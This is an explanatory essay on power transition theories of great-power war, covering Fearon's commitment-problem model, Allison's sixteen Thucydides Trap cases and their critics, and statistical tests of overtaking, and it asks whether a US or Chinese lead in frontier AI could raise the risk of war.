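# Power transitions and the risk of war in US-China competition over advanced AI

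## What a power transition is and how it could cause war

A power transition occurs when a rising state overtakes, or threatens to overtake, the leading one. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s that such transitions make war between great powers more likely. The idea has since entered public debate, most often through a Harvard project that counted sixteen cases of a rising power, twelve of which ended in war. By convention, the state that leads at the start of a case is called the ruling power, and the state gaining on it is called the rising power. Most current writing treats the United States as the ruling power and China as the rising power.

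Competition between the United States and China over frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given date, raises the question of whether a lead in AI is the kind of shift that theories of great-power war describe. The theorists had populations, factories and armies in mind. AI looks more like a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds use across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. It is not obvious how a lead in such a technology turns into power over another state.

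*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that seems close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for a state to get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can deliver such a lead, but they worry that a rival government might believe it could and attack before the United States got there. In this scenario the state gaining power is already ahead, whereas in the classic theories it is a challenger catching up.

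### Three accounts of who attacks

The phrase "power transition" goes back to A. F. K. Organski's *World Politics* (1958). Organski and Kugler restated and tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their account, the world's states form a pyramid, with the dominant nation at the top and the great powers just below it, benefiting less from the international order. The challengers are states that grew to full strength after others had built that order and divided its benefits. They are dissatisfied and want to change the rules and the distribution of benefits that the dominant nation upholds. War becomes likely as a challenger nears parity with the dominant nation, a rough equality of power that scholars often define as the weaker state having at least 80 percent of the stronger's power. The challenger starts the war, usually while it is still the weaker side.

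This reverses the older balance-of-power theory, in which equal power keeps the peace and the stronger side attacks. In that theory, a state grows stronger mainly by gaining allies or winning over its rival's. Organski and Kugler instead traced power to a country's population, its productivity, and its government's ability to draw on both, and diplomacy can do little about shifts in these.

I find one step hard to follow

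A sceptic might ask why a dissatisfied challenger would start a war while it is still the weaker state. Dissatisfaction gives it a motive to fight, but the growth that makes it dangerous is also its best reason to wait, because it could fight later from a stronger position.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) traces great wars to a mismatch between the international order and the distribution of power. The victor of one great war sets rules, borders and a hierarchy of prestige that fit the distribution of power at the time. States then gain power at different rates while the order changes little, and the ruling power spends more each decade to uphold it. Reform or retreat can close the gap, but in Gilpin's reading of history a great war has usually closed it. Either side may start that war. The rising state may push for changes that its rival will not grant, or the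 ruling power may attack while it is still strong enough.

In the preventive account, the declining state starts the war. Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. The declining state foresees a weaker bargaining position, growing demands from its rival and perhaps a later war on worse terms, so it decides to fight now. The shift in power matters more to that decision than the particular quarrel. Dale Copeland developed the most fully integrated version of this account in 2000, and Levy draws on it for the claim that decline is more dangerous when there are two great powers than when there are several. With several, a declining state may find allies to deter its rival later, and a war with that rival would leave it exposed to the others.

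Levy knows of no war that the motive was sufficient to cause by itself, and he prefers to treat it as one cause among several rather than as the defining feature of a type of war.

### The commitment problem in two periods

Decline alone does not explain a war. War is costly, so both states would be better off if they agreed beforehand on some division of whatever is in dispute. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) sought to explain why states fail to reach such an agreement. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so a theory of power transitions has to explain why it doesn't buy its rival off.

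Fearon argues that a power transition can cause war through a commitment problem, in which a state that is about to gain power cannot credibly promise not to use it. The declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

In a simple model of this process, two states divide a stake worth 1 unit in every period, forever. Each values a unit next period at d units now, where d, the discount factor, is below 1. The stake over all periods, including the current one, is therefore worth 1/(1−d) now. The rising state would win a war now with probability p1, and a war in any later period with a higher probability, p2. The winner keeps the whole stake from then on. Fighting itself causes losses of cD to the declining state and cR to the rising state, measured in units of one period's stake. "Rising" means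 only that a state's odds of victory are improving, so the rising state may already be ahead.

By fighting now, the declining state can expect

(1 − p1)/(1−d) − cD.

Suppose it waits instead. The most that the rising state can hand over in the present period is everything, which is worth 1. After that its generosity has a limit. From the next period it could fight and expect p2/(1−d) − cR, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. The declining state can count on the remainder at best, discounted by d, and waiting is worth no more than

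1 + d·[(1 − p2)/(1−d) + cR].

War pays the declining state if the first amount exceeds the second. Multiplying both by (1−d) and rearranging gives

d·p2 − p1 > (1−d)(cD + d·cR).

The left side measures the coming shift in power, and the right side measures what war would waste. This is a special case of a condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006): bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the surplus the two states save by not fighting.

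Take d = 0.9, so that the whole stake is worth 10 units, with p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.7. The left side is 0.63 − 0.4 = 0.23. If each state loses 1 unit by fighting, whoever wins, the right side is 0.19. The declining state then prefers war, because it expects 5 units from fighting now and at most 4.6 from waiting. If each state loses 2 units by fighting, the right side is 0.38. Peace is then possible, because the declining state expects 4 units from fighting now and can get up to 5.5 by waiting.

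In the case where war is less destructive, fighting leaves the declining state with 5 and the rising state with 3, out of a stake worth 10. A permanent split of 6 to 4 would leave both better off. But one period later the rising state could expect 6 from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 4. Both governments can foresee this, so the declining state has no reason to trust the rising state's offer of a permanent split.

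The argument fails if war is costly enough. Even a rise from no chance of victory to certain victory brings the left side only to 0.9, so no shift is large enough once war costs each state more than about 4.7 units, or nearly the whole stake between them. Powell reached a similar limit by assuming that war destroys a fixed share of the stake and that states are very patient. His formula requires the chance of victory to shift by more than 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the stake, and no shift is large enough if war destroys half.

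These figures are the most favorable to peace, because they assume that the rising state offers all it credibly can. Fearon instead assumed that the rising state sets the terms and, once strong, leaves its rival just enough to keep it from fighting. War then starts much more easily. If war costs each state 2 units, the declining state gets 1.9 units from waiting and 4 from war, and war remains its better option until the declining state's own costs reach 5. (His published inequality, d·p2 − p1 > cD(1−d)², would put that limit at 23, but it holds only while the rising state's later demand stays below the whole stake.) The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how the two sides would bargain, which nobody knows for most pairs of states.

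The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same rise from 0.4 to 0.7 takes three periods, in steps of 0.1, the left side never exceeds 0.05. With costs of 1 each, the rising state's rival no longer gains from war, as it did when the rise was faster. The rising state has time to make concessions while it is still weak enough for its rival to believe them.

### Assumptions that carry the result

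The model assumes that war is decisive, so that one side wins everything and the shift in power stops. This is a strong assumption for any war, and it is questionable for AI because bombing a data centre does not remove the researchers, designs or factories that could replace it. Levy argues more generally that the benefit of a limited strike may be too brief to justify the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection to the theory. They argue that it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem short of destroying one of the states, yet most wars end with both still standing.

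A short lead reassures a rival only if the leader cannot use it to secure something permanent. Levy reports that Britain's leaders chose appeasement in the mid-1930s largely because they expected Germany's gains not to last, and Patell and Guest suggest that a rival that expects to catch up in AI would need less reassurance. But if p2 fell back to 0.4 after a single period, the rising state could still fight during that period and keep what it won, so the most it could credibly promise would not change.

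Both states in the model also know p1 and p2 and agree on them, but in practice they may not. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army, but saying so would have convinced no one, and revealing its plan of attack might have spoiled it. Fearon's other main explanation for war between rational states is private information of this kind, combined with reasons to misrepresent it. This could occur alongside a commitment problem. For example, a government might overrate its rival's AI programme, and the rival might have no safe way to correct the mistake.

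In the model, states also cannot slow the shift in power or share the gains from it. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example. In Liu and Wen's model (*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, 2021), a rising state keeps its trade barriers up to make war less likely, because a smaller market gives the declining state less to fight for. They are mainly concerned with trade war, and argue that China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 removed this kind of protection against conflict between China and the United States.

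Powell also shows that when factions compete for control of a state, the one in office may prefer war to a settlement that is better for the country, if winning would help it stay in office. In another of his results, a state may attack even when it expects no shift in power, because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. An expensive arms race could create that motive even if neither side pulled ahead.

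### Preventive and pre-emptive war

A state launches a pre-emptive attack when it thinks it is about to be attacked, and a preventive war when it fears a decline in its power that may be years away. Levy distinguishes the two by motive: a state that pre-empts does not want war but believes it is imminent, while a state that starts a preventive war wants to fight now to avoid a worse war later.

Fearon explains pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff. Suppose that attacking rather than defending raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war (as shares of the stake). Then, under any peaceful division, at least one side would do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war on its own. European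 leaders in 1914 thought it was very important to strike first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July.

Powell showed that pre-emptive and preventive war share the same underlying mechanism. A state that waits gives its rival the first-strike advantage, which is a large and very rapid shift in power. The distinction still matters for evidence and for policy. Historians look for pre-emption in mobilisation orders and warning times, and for prevention in forecasts of where a rival will stand in five years. Writing about AI often confuses the two terms. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to the approach of superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war, but the danger it describes is preventive, because the attack would come before one state develops the technology.

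### A lead, an overtaking and an expected shift

People tend to confuse three things in public debates about AI. A lead is a gap between two states at a given time. An overtaking occurs when the state that was behind moves ahead. An expected shift is a belief that the odds of winning a war are about to change.

When a lead stays the same size, p2 equals p1, so the left side of the inequality is negative and the declining state has no reason to attack. Organski and Kugler look for one state overtaking another, but the preventive account does not require that. Levy cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 as examples of a limited shift that provoked force because it threatened to carry the rival across a threshold, in this case the nuclear one.

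An expected shift can also favour the state that is already ahead, as in the scenario that worries Patell and Guest. Organski's theory explains little about that case, since the challenger is falling behind. The commitment problem still applies, but the leading state's chance of winning has less room to rise. If that chance is already 0.7, even certain victory next period brings the left side of the inequality only to 0.2, and peace is possible if war costs each state slightly more than 1 unit. Levy observes that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, with Japan in 1941 as an important exception.

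Four questions follow, and they apply to cases that ended in peace as much as to those that ended in war.

1. Which state gains? The answer determines who has a motive to attack early, and it may be the ruling power that gains.

2. In what resource? Levy calls it an unexplored question which kinds of power frighten a declining state most. Germany in 1914 worried about the forces Russia would have by 1917, Japan in 1941 about raw materials and American industry. In the mid-1930s France feared the German army and Britain the German air force. Standard measures of national power, built from totals such as population and output, can miss a sudden step like the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway. For AI, a lead might lie in models, in chips or in the use that armed forces make of them.

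3. How much do the odds of winning a war change? This is the gap between p1 and p2, and a state can gain a great deal of wealth or prestige without moving it much. It is also the hardest of the four to answer, because the odds that mattered were the ones that leaders believed at the time.

4. How fast does the shift come, and how foreseeably? A fast shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or strike a bargain. But a state cannot forestall a decline that it does not see coming, and a surprise breakthrough may be over before anyone can react to it. The dangerous combination is a large shift that arrives quickly and that the losing side expects while it can still fight.

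## The sixteen rising-power cases in Harvard's file

Most public claims about how often rising powers fight ruling ones come from a single list. Harvard political scientist Graham Allison compiled it with a team at the university's Belfer Center and based his book *Destined for War* (2017) on it. The team found sixteen rivalries between a rising and a ruling power since the late fifteenth century, and twelve ended in war. Allison calls the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Athens's growth and the fear it caused in Sparta.

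Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, found that up to 2012, at most seven works a year mentioned both the phrase "Thucydides Trap" and China. By 2019, more than 500 did.

### How Allison's team built the list

The team wanted to find every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, they started from broad histories such as A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* and Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and from political science by Gilpin and Levy. They noted each rivalry between rising and ruling powers identified in these works and compared it with leading accounts of the episode. Where historians differed significantly, they followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They tried not to add their own interpretations.

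Allison's team claims to have sought every case its argument covers, including those that ended in peace. A complete list would avoid the usual worries about selection bias, because it would not be a sample. But the list seems to be incomplete. The team itself asks readers for further cases, and its summary of the Hapsburg-French rivalry contains a good candidate that has no row in Harvard's table. A rising France fought Spain in the early 1600s and later became the leading power in Europe again. In his contribution to *Roundtable XII-2* by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), a set of reviews of a book on the Trap, Levy counts this shift from Spanish to French dominance among the power transitions of the modern era.

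Historians also tend to write more about rivalries that led to war than about those that did not, so a search of their books is likely to reproduce that imbalance. Two of the works the team searched, Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* and Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System*, are explicitly about war.

The team records whether each case led to war, which it defines as military conflict causing at least 1,000 deaths a year. This threshold comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars. The supposed cause is a rapid shift in the balance of power between a major ruling power and a rival that could displace it. The team sets no threshold for such a shift. It uses "rise" and "rule" in what it calls their conventional senses, and concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. It considers GDP a starting point, but thinks one must also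 judge a country's technology, organisation, government and culture. The team also takes perceptions into account, because Sparta's fear turned Athenian growth into a cause of war.

The project therefore identifies who was gaining and in what, but it does not consistently measure the size or speed of the gain. In the bargaining model, size and speed determine whether a declining state prefers war.

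### The cases

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* contains the following rivalries.

| No. | Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Domain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | Global empire and trade | No war |
| 2 | First half of 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Land power in western Europe | Hapsburg-Valois Wars (1519–59) |
| 3 | 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Land power in central and eastern Europe, sea power in the Mediterranean | Ottoman-Hapsburg wars, including 1526–66, 1593–1606 and 1683–99 |
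| 4 | First half of 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Land and sea power in northern Europe | Part of the Thirty Years' War (1630–48) |
| 5 | Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Global empire, sea power and trade | Anglo-Dutch Wars (1652–74) |
| 6 | Late 17th to mid-18th centuries | France | Great Britain | Global empire and European land power | Four wars: Nine Years' (1689–97), Spanish Succession (1701–14), Austrian Succession (1740–48) and Seven Years' (1756–63) |
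| 7 | Late 18th and early 19th centuries | United Kingdom | France | Land and sea power in Europe | French Revolutionary Wars (1792–1802), Napoleonic Wars (1803–15) |
| 8 | Mid-19th century | France (land), United Kingdom (sea) | Russia | Global empire, influence in Central Asia and the eastern Mediterranean | Crimean War (1853–56) |
| 9 | Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Land power in Europe | Franco-Prussian War (1870–71) |
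| 10 | Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Land and sea power in East Asia | Sino-Japanese War (1894–95), Russo-Japanese War (1904–5) |
| 11 | Early 20th century | United Kingdom | United States | Global economic dominance, naval supremacy in the Western Hemisphere | No war |
| 12 | Early 20th century | United Kingdom, with France and Russia | Germany | Land power in Europe and global sea power | First World War (1914–18) |
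| 13 | Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, United Kingdom | Germany | Land and sea power in Europe | Second World War (1939–45) |
| 14 | Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Land and sea power in "Europe" (evidently a slip for the Asia-Pacific) | Second World War (1941–45) |
| 15 | 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | Global power | No war |
| 16 | 1990s to present | United Kingdom and France | Germany | Political influence in Europe | No war |

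By the team's count, only six of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 in the Correlates of War data meet its criteria, so about 94 percent fall outside the theory. The table gives six whether one counts rows or wars, because Japan's row (case 10) covers two wars and the Second World War takes up two rows. Power transitions may still be dangerous, and the six include both world wars. But an estimate of the overall risk of war between two states has to account for many other causes too.

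Under the method, the ruling power's primacy can be in a region or "in a particular domain", and the team's example of a domain is Britain's control of the seas in the nineteenth century. A broad reading of "domain" would include leadership in frontier AI, but no row of the table concerns primacy in a technology. In the case summaries, technology is a source of strength, for instance Sweden's artillery or Prussia's railways, and the contest is over territory, trade, sea power or political influence.

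A researcher who adds AI as a domain would have to apply the same rule to the past. The case summaries mention several overtakings in a single industry: Prussia passed France in iron and steel in the 1860s, Germany passed Britain in steel before 1914, and the Soviet Union passed the United States in iron and steel in the early 1970s. If a lead in one industry is enough, the set of cases becomes far larger, and nobody has counted how many of the additional cases ended in war. The alternative is to count AI only if it shifts the overall balance of power between two states. That keeps the old list usable, but it assumes an answer to the harder question of whether AI shifts that balance.

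### Recoding individual cases

Coding a case means using a stated rule to record which power was rising, in what respect, when, and whether war followed. Several rows of the table could reasonably be coded differently.

The team treats the four wars between France and Great Britain over 74 years (case 6) as one case with one outcome. Counting each war separately raises the share of cases that ended in war from 75 percent (12 in 16) to 79 percent (15 in 19). But the two states were also at peace for long stretches, including 26 years between the second war and the third. Counting the three intervals of peace as outcomes too lowers the share to 68 percent (15 in 22).

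It is also unclear who was rising in this case. When the first of the four wars began, France had the largest army and navy in Europe, and Louis XIV had been seizing territory beyond his borders. The team's summary describes William of Orange as wanting England's help to suppress "France's rise". France was then both the ruling power and the state whose growth alarmed its neighbours. Classifying France as the rising power would still leave 12 of the 16 cases ending in war, but the lesson would change, because the danger would come from a leading state that was pulling further ahead.

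Other rows contain states that only appeared to be rising. By 1853 Russia had a larger army than Britain and France combined, but the Crimean War then exposed its weakness. In the 1960s Paul Samuelson's best-selling economics textbook projected that Soviet output would overtake American output by the mid-1980s, but it never did. Both cases belong on the list if the test is whether leaders expected a shift in power. But the same test would also admit other false alarms about a rival's growth that ended quietly, which historians have less reason to record.

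The Second World War appears twice in the file, as cases 13 and 14. Merging them gives 11 wars in 15 cases, or 73 percent. The First World War could instead be split into two cases, because the team says that Germany also faced a "second Thucydides Trap" with a rising Russia. Germany would be the ruling power in the new case, and the total would be 13 wars in 17 cases, or 76 percent. Levy thinks that Allison mischaracterises the First World War as an Anglo-German struggle, and that Germany mainly feared Russia.

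Coalitions cause a different problem, because whether a rising state is near parity depends heavily on which states' strength one adds together. Japan fought China and Russia in separate wars ten years apart, so it is odd to treat the two as a joint ruling power. Splitting the case in two also gives 13 wars in 17 cases. In case 13 the ruling powers are the Soviet Union, France and the United Kingdom, yet the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany a week before Germany invaded Poland. To show how fast Germany rearmed, the team compares its defence spending with that of France and Britain alone.

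Harvard's file counts case 1, Portugal and Spain, as peaceful, although Portugal fought a war against Isabella of Castile and her husband Ferdinand of Aragon from 1475 to 1479. The team explains in a footnote that it leaves this war out because Portugal was trying to acquire Castile by inheritance, not acting out of fear of a rising neighbour. That may be right as history, but the wars of the Spanish and Austrian successions also began as inheritance disputes, and the table counts both as outcomes of a power transition. Including the Portuguese war would raise the total to 13 wars in 16 cases, or 81 percent.

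Making any one of these changes alone keeps the share of cases that ended in war between 68 and 81 percent. The headline figure is therefore fairly robust to how a single case is coded, but much less robust to which rivalries are included.

### What twelve in sixteen can bear

If the cases were independent draws from a process with a fixed chance of war, and the United States and China were the next draw, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would be about 51 to 90 percent by the Wilson method, which is standard for small samples. The exact binomial method is more cautious and gives 48 to 93 percent.

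Hanania grants that the result would pass conventional tests of significance if the research behind it were sound, but that depends on the test. If war and peace were equally likely, twelve or more wars would occur in sixteen cases about 3.8 percent of the time, below the usual 5 percent threshold. Researchers usually also count equally lopsided results in favour of peace, which doubles the figure to 7.7 percent, so the result fails that test.

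The cases are not independent, so even these intervals are too narrow. Britain or France appears in ten of the sixteen cases, and Germany is the rising power in four. The settlement of the First World War shaped the German challenge that led to the Second, and memories of both wars influenced how Germany behaved after 1990. If the sixteen cases held only as much information as eight independent ones, with the same share of wars, the Wilson interval would widen to 41–93 percent.

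The share of rivalries that ended in war is also not a forecast for any particular period. The wars in the Ottoman row span more than 170 years, whereas Japan and the United States (case 14) went from the seizure of Manchuria to Pearl Harbor in ten. A government can't tell from the file which timescale applies to its own rivalry, and the annual risk depends on it. A 75 percent chance of war spread evenly over 50 years would be about 2.7 percent a year, while the same chance spread over ten years would be about 13 percent a year.

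Both cases after 1945 ended in peace, compared with two of the fourteen before. If the four peaceful outcomes were scattered at random over the sixteen rows, they would include both of the last two rows one time in twenty. Several good reasons, especially nuclear weapons, support treating 1945 as a break, but with no wars in only two cases, the Wilson interval for the rate of war runs from zero to about 66 percent. The case of Germany against Britain and France is also a weak test, since the three were allies throughout.

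The file also has no comparison group. Without knowing how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other, one cannot tell whether a power transition makes war more likely. European great powers fought often before 1945, so a high rate of war among rising and ruling powers may be due as much to the period as to power transitions.

### Definitions and a second attempt at the list

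Hanania objects that nobody could apply the project's definitions to a new case. He asks whether a state that closes a fifth of the gap in GDP over ten years is rising rapidly, and whether it would still count if that took fifty years. He also cannot see why Germany's growing influence since the 1990s is a case while the American takeover of France's role in Indochina is not. The fact that France gave up its position there does not seem to explain the difference, because Britain and France did not resist Germany's new role by force either.

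The Belfer Center says that no agreed metric exists, so it relies on the judgement of leading historians. This is reasonable for a collection of case studies, and a metric would not have settled everything. Chan (2021) points out in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* that the Soviet Union overtook the United States on the Composite Index of National Capability, which uses quantities such as steel output and military personnel, just before the Soviet collapse. But if the definitions rest on judgement, another team with the same books may produce a different list.

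A replication project at New York University says it used Harvard's variables, method and literature, and it arrived at 21 cases. It dropped three as mainly dynastic or religious, which left 12 wars in 18 cases, or 67 percent. By its count, applying the same exclusion to Harvard's list leaves 10 wars in 14 cases, or 71 percent. The project's website credits graduate students and faculty but does not name them, so readers cannot check who chose the cases or what expertise they have.

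The NYU group's cuts to Harvard's list look inconsistent. The group removed France's rivalries with the Hapsburgs and with Britain but kept Sweden's war against the Hapsburgs, in which the Swedish king raised money as the champion of Protestantism.

The two percentages are close, but this is weak confirmation because the second team followed the first team's method and read the same books. The difference between 16 cases and 21 is more informative. If the second team followed the method as it says it did, the method does not determine which cases to include.

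### Omitted causes and omitted cases

Hanania also argues that the file leaves out other causes of war and peace, above all the passage of time. Nuclear weapons, satellite imagery, faster communication between leaders and the growth of wealth since the Industrial Revolution separate the present from most of the sixteen cases. He compares this to the link between recessions and death rates, since hard times raised mortality through most of history, but in the United States health improved during the Great Depression and mortality rose in the boom of the 1920s.

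Allison's team does discuss such causes in individual cases. They report that most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction for the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also credit the threat of excommunication for helping keep the peace between Spain and Portugal, and the American military presence in Europe for Germany's restraint after 1990. These explanations seem plausible, but they make it harder to justify pooling the cases. If nuclear weapons prevented a war between the superpowers, twelve wars fought before any two rivals both had them are a poor guide to two nuclear powers today.

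Hanania's most serious objection is that a rising state enters the file only if it threatens to displace a ruling one, which depends on what both governments want as well as on how fast their countries grow. He compares the method to picking out the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how often they fight, and then predicting a fight between any two people with strong arms. If China had grown as it did but shown no interest in challenging the American position in East Asia, it would never have become a case.

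If the United States and China are already rivals, there is some reason to consult a record of rivals. But the file would then support a different claim, about how often hostile rivals fight when one of them is rising, and the hostility might explain most of the wars. It could not show that growth, or a lead in a technology, turns two states into rivals.

Chan makes a similar complaint about the choice of cases, noting that the list omits the Opium Wars against a declining China and the Spanish-American War. It also omits peaceful overtakings, at least in economic size: Germany passed Russia; Japan passed Britain, France and Germany; and China has since passed all five. Adding these nine pairs of states to the file as peaceful cases would lower the share of wars to 12 in 25, or 48 percent. Also adding the Spanish-American War and the two Opium Wars would raise it to 15 in 28, or 54 percent.

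Allison could fairly object that Japan never threatened to displace Britain from anything Britain would have fought for. But that objection illustrates Hanania's point that the figure depends on whether one starts from changes in power or from threats.

The Belfer Center is considering more cases for a second phase of the project. Hanania counted fourteen candidates on its website, seven of which ended in war. Adding them all would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 percent, with a Wilson interval of roughly 46 to 78 percent. He counts one war in seven cases since the middle of the twentieth century. If those seven include the two already in the file, the other five are candidates, one of which ended in war.

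The second phase has a wider scope that includes regional contests and states that are not major powers, so these totals do not simply correct the original figure. The United States and China may be more like the original sixteen pairs than like those additions. Still, the number of candidates is hard to reconcile with the claim to have covered every case.

### Allison's reply

Allison answers his critics in an appendix to *Destined for War* titled "Seven Straw Men". The fifth objection is that sixteen cases are too few to support claims about laws or regularities. According to Hanania, Allison agrees. He describes the project as exploratory and denies that it offers "iron laws" or data fit for statistical work.

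The appendix makes a large concession when it disclaims using the share of wars in the file as evidence about the odds of the next one. Hanania finds this hard to reconcile with Allison's essay in the *Atlantic*, which used the share in that way when it summarised the sixteen cases and concluded that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". Hanania adds that sample size was never the main problem, since sixteen well-chosen cases could be informative.

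Allison does not think war is inevitable, as Chan acknowledges, though critics sometimes argue as if he did. The four peaceful cases matter to his argument because they suggest how governments might avoid war. His book describes several strategies for the United States, including accommodation and a negotiated long peace. Readers can draw warnings and possible remedies from the sixteen cases without accepting the 75 percent figure.

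Levy also warns against equating Allison's argument with Organski's theory. For Organski, a rising state fights only if it is dissatisfied with the existing order. The peaceful rise of the United States past Britain fits this theory, since Americans were arguably content with that order and wanted a larger share of it. Allison sets no such condition, so Levy regards the Anglo-American case as a problem for the Trap. Evidence against Harvard's file is therefore not necessarily evidence against power transition theory, although Levy adds that scholars have no accepted way to measure dissatisfaction.

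### Athens and Sparta

The Peloponnesian War, which inspired the term "Thucydides Trap", is not among the sixteen cases, so a mistake about Thucydides would not change the number of cases that ended in war. It could still affect the explanation of how rising power leads to war.

Athens was a democracy that drew its strength from trade and a navy. Sparta was an agrarian oligarchy with the stronger infantry, and it led an older alliance of Greek cities. Thucydides wrote that the "truest cause" of the war, and the one least spoken of, was the growth of Athenian power, which frightened the Spartans and forced them to fight. Chan cites this passage in the historian Donald Kagan's translation, and it supports Allison's reading.

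The rest of Thucydides' history complicates this explanation of the war. The war grew out of a quarrel between Corinth and Corcyra, two lesser cities that drew in the larger powers. Assemblies in Athens and Sparta debated whether to fight, and some speakers changed their minds. Chan, drawing on work by Jonathan Kirshner, stresses how often Thucydides shows that events could have gone another way. Kirshner thinks the main lesson is about overconfidence, since Athens ruined itself through reckless ambition. Chan adds that nobody knows whether power was shifting between the two cities before the war, because the evidence consists of what their leaders said.

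Other scholars of Thucydides are similarly sceptical. Platias and Trigkas, in *Unravelling the Thucydides' Trap*, attribute the catchphrase to misreadings of him. David Welch argues in E-International Relations' *Can the United States and China avoid A Thucydides Trap?* that much of Thucydides' history contradicts the realist interpretation, in which the distribution of power drives events. He also thinks the history is rich enough to support almost any theory. Even McKinney (2017), who defends Allison against a harsh review in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap*, accepts that Allison's interpretation of Thucydides has problems.

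Allison's team can reply that it never made growth the only cause, since its method gives weight to fear as well as power, but this doesn't settle what Sparta feared. Chan reports James Lee's argument that Sparta feared Athens's imperial expansion, which had made Athens powerful by forcing others to pay tribute. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* similarly attributes Sparta's alarm to the way Athens coerced its allies into an empire. On this reading, Sparta was reacting to what it saw Athens do, and might have worried less about a city that had grown equally rich at home.

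The sixteen cases have the same ambiguity. The Ottoman Empire, Sweden, revolutionary France, nineteenth-century Russia and Prussia in the 1860s all gained much of their strength by conquest or annexation, and all five rivalries ended in war. In such cases, the state's rise and its aggression were largely the same events, so the file offers no way to separate their effects. Outcomes varied more for states that rose mainly through trade and industry. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, but Germany's rise before 1914 ended in war. An AI advantage built at home would resemble the American and German cases more than the other five.

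## The statistical record of overtaking and war

Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger* selects its cases by rule, whereas Harvard's team found its cases by reading histories of rivalry. Organski and Kugler identified the states strong enough to compete for first place, which they called contenders, and paired each with every other. They divided the century or so before 1975 into periods and, using gross national product to measure power, recorded whether each pair was unequal, roughly equal, or equal with one state overtaking the other. They counted pairs even if nothing happened between the two states, so their test has a comparison group, which the Harvard file lacks.

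In ten of the twenty cases involving contenders, one state overtook the other, and five of those ten ended in a major war. The other ten cases, four between unequal states and six between roughly equal ones, all stayed at peace. If the five wars had been distributed at random among the twenty cases, all five would have fallen on overtakings about 1.6 percent of the time. Equality without overtaking did not appear to lead to war, which counts against summarising the theory as "parity causes war".

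The link between overtaking and war disappeared when Organski and Kugler included all the great powers. Their choice of periods is also open to criticism. Kim (1992) reports in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* that they thought the relevant changes in power took place over about twenty years before each war. A period that ends at a war includes whatever growth came before it, but peaceful years have no similar event to mark where a period should end.

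Organski and Kugler also found that the losers of major wars made up their losses in less than two decades, after which all the combatants stood where they would have without the war. They called this the phoenix factor. If this holds generally, it weakens the case for preventive war, because a declining state that wins gains only a delay of perhaps twenty years, whereas the bargaining model assumed that the winner keeps everything permanently.

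### What later tests changed

Houweling and Siccama had "very serious objections" to the original procedure in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988). They reran the test with different data on national power, compiled by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons, and the link between overtaking and war now held for all great powers as well as for the strongest few. *Escalation to world war* (1992) gives the full counts. To keep the timing of wars from influencing the choice of periods, they divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight spans, most about twenty years long. They counted two states as equal if their shares of power differed by 20 percent or less.

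The table shows how many pairs fought in each group.

| Test | Unequal | Roughly equal, no overtaking | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The War Ledger*, contenders | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Houweling and Siccama, all great powers | 17 of 75 (23%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Houweling and Siccama, three or four strongest | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Overtaking roughly doubled the rate of war among the great powers, while equal power without overtaking made no difference to it. This is better evidence than Harvard's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases. However, 21 of the 33 pairs that fought had seen no overtaking, so the original test's finding that every war followed an overtaking did not hold up.

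The counts also contain less information than they appear to, because the eleven warring pairs among the strongest states come from only five wars: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the Korean War. In each world war, Germany's fighting against Britain, Russia and the United States counts as three pairs, although the decisions to fight were hardly independent.

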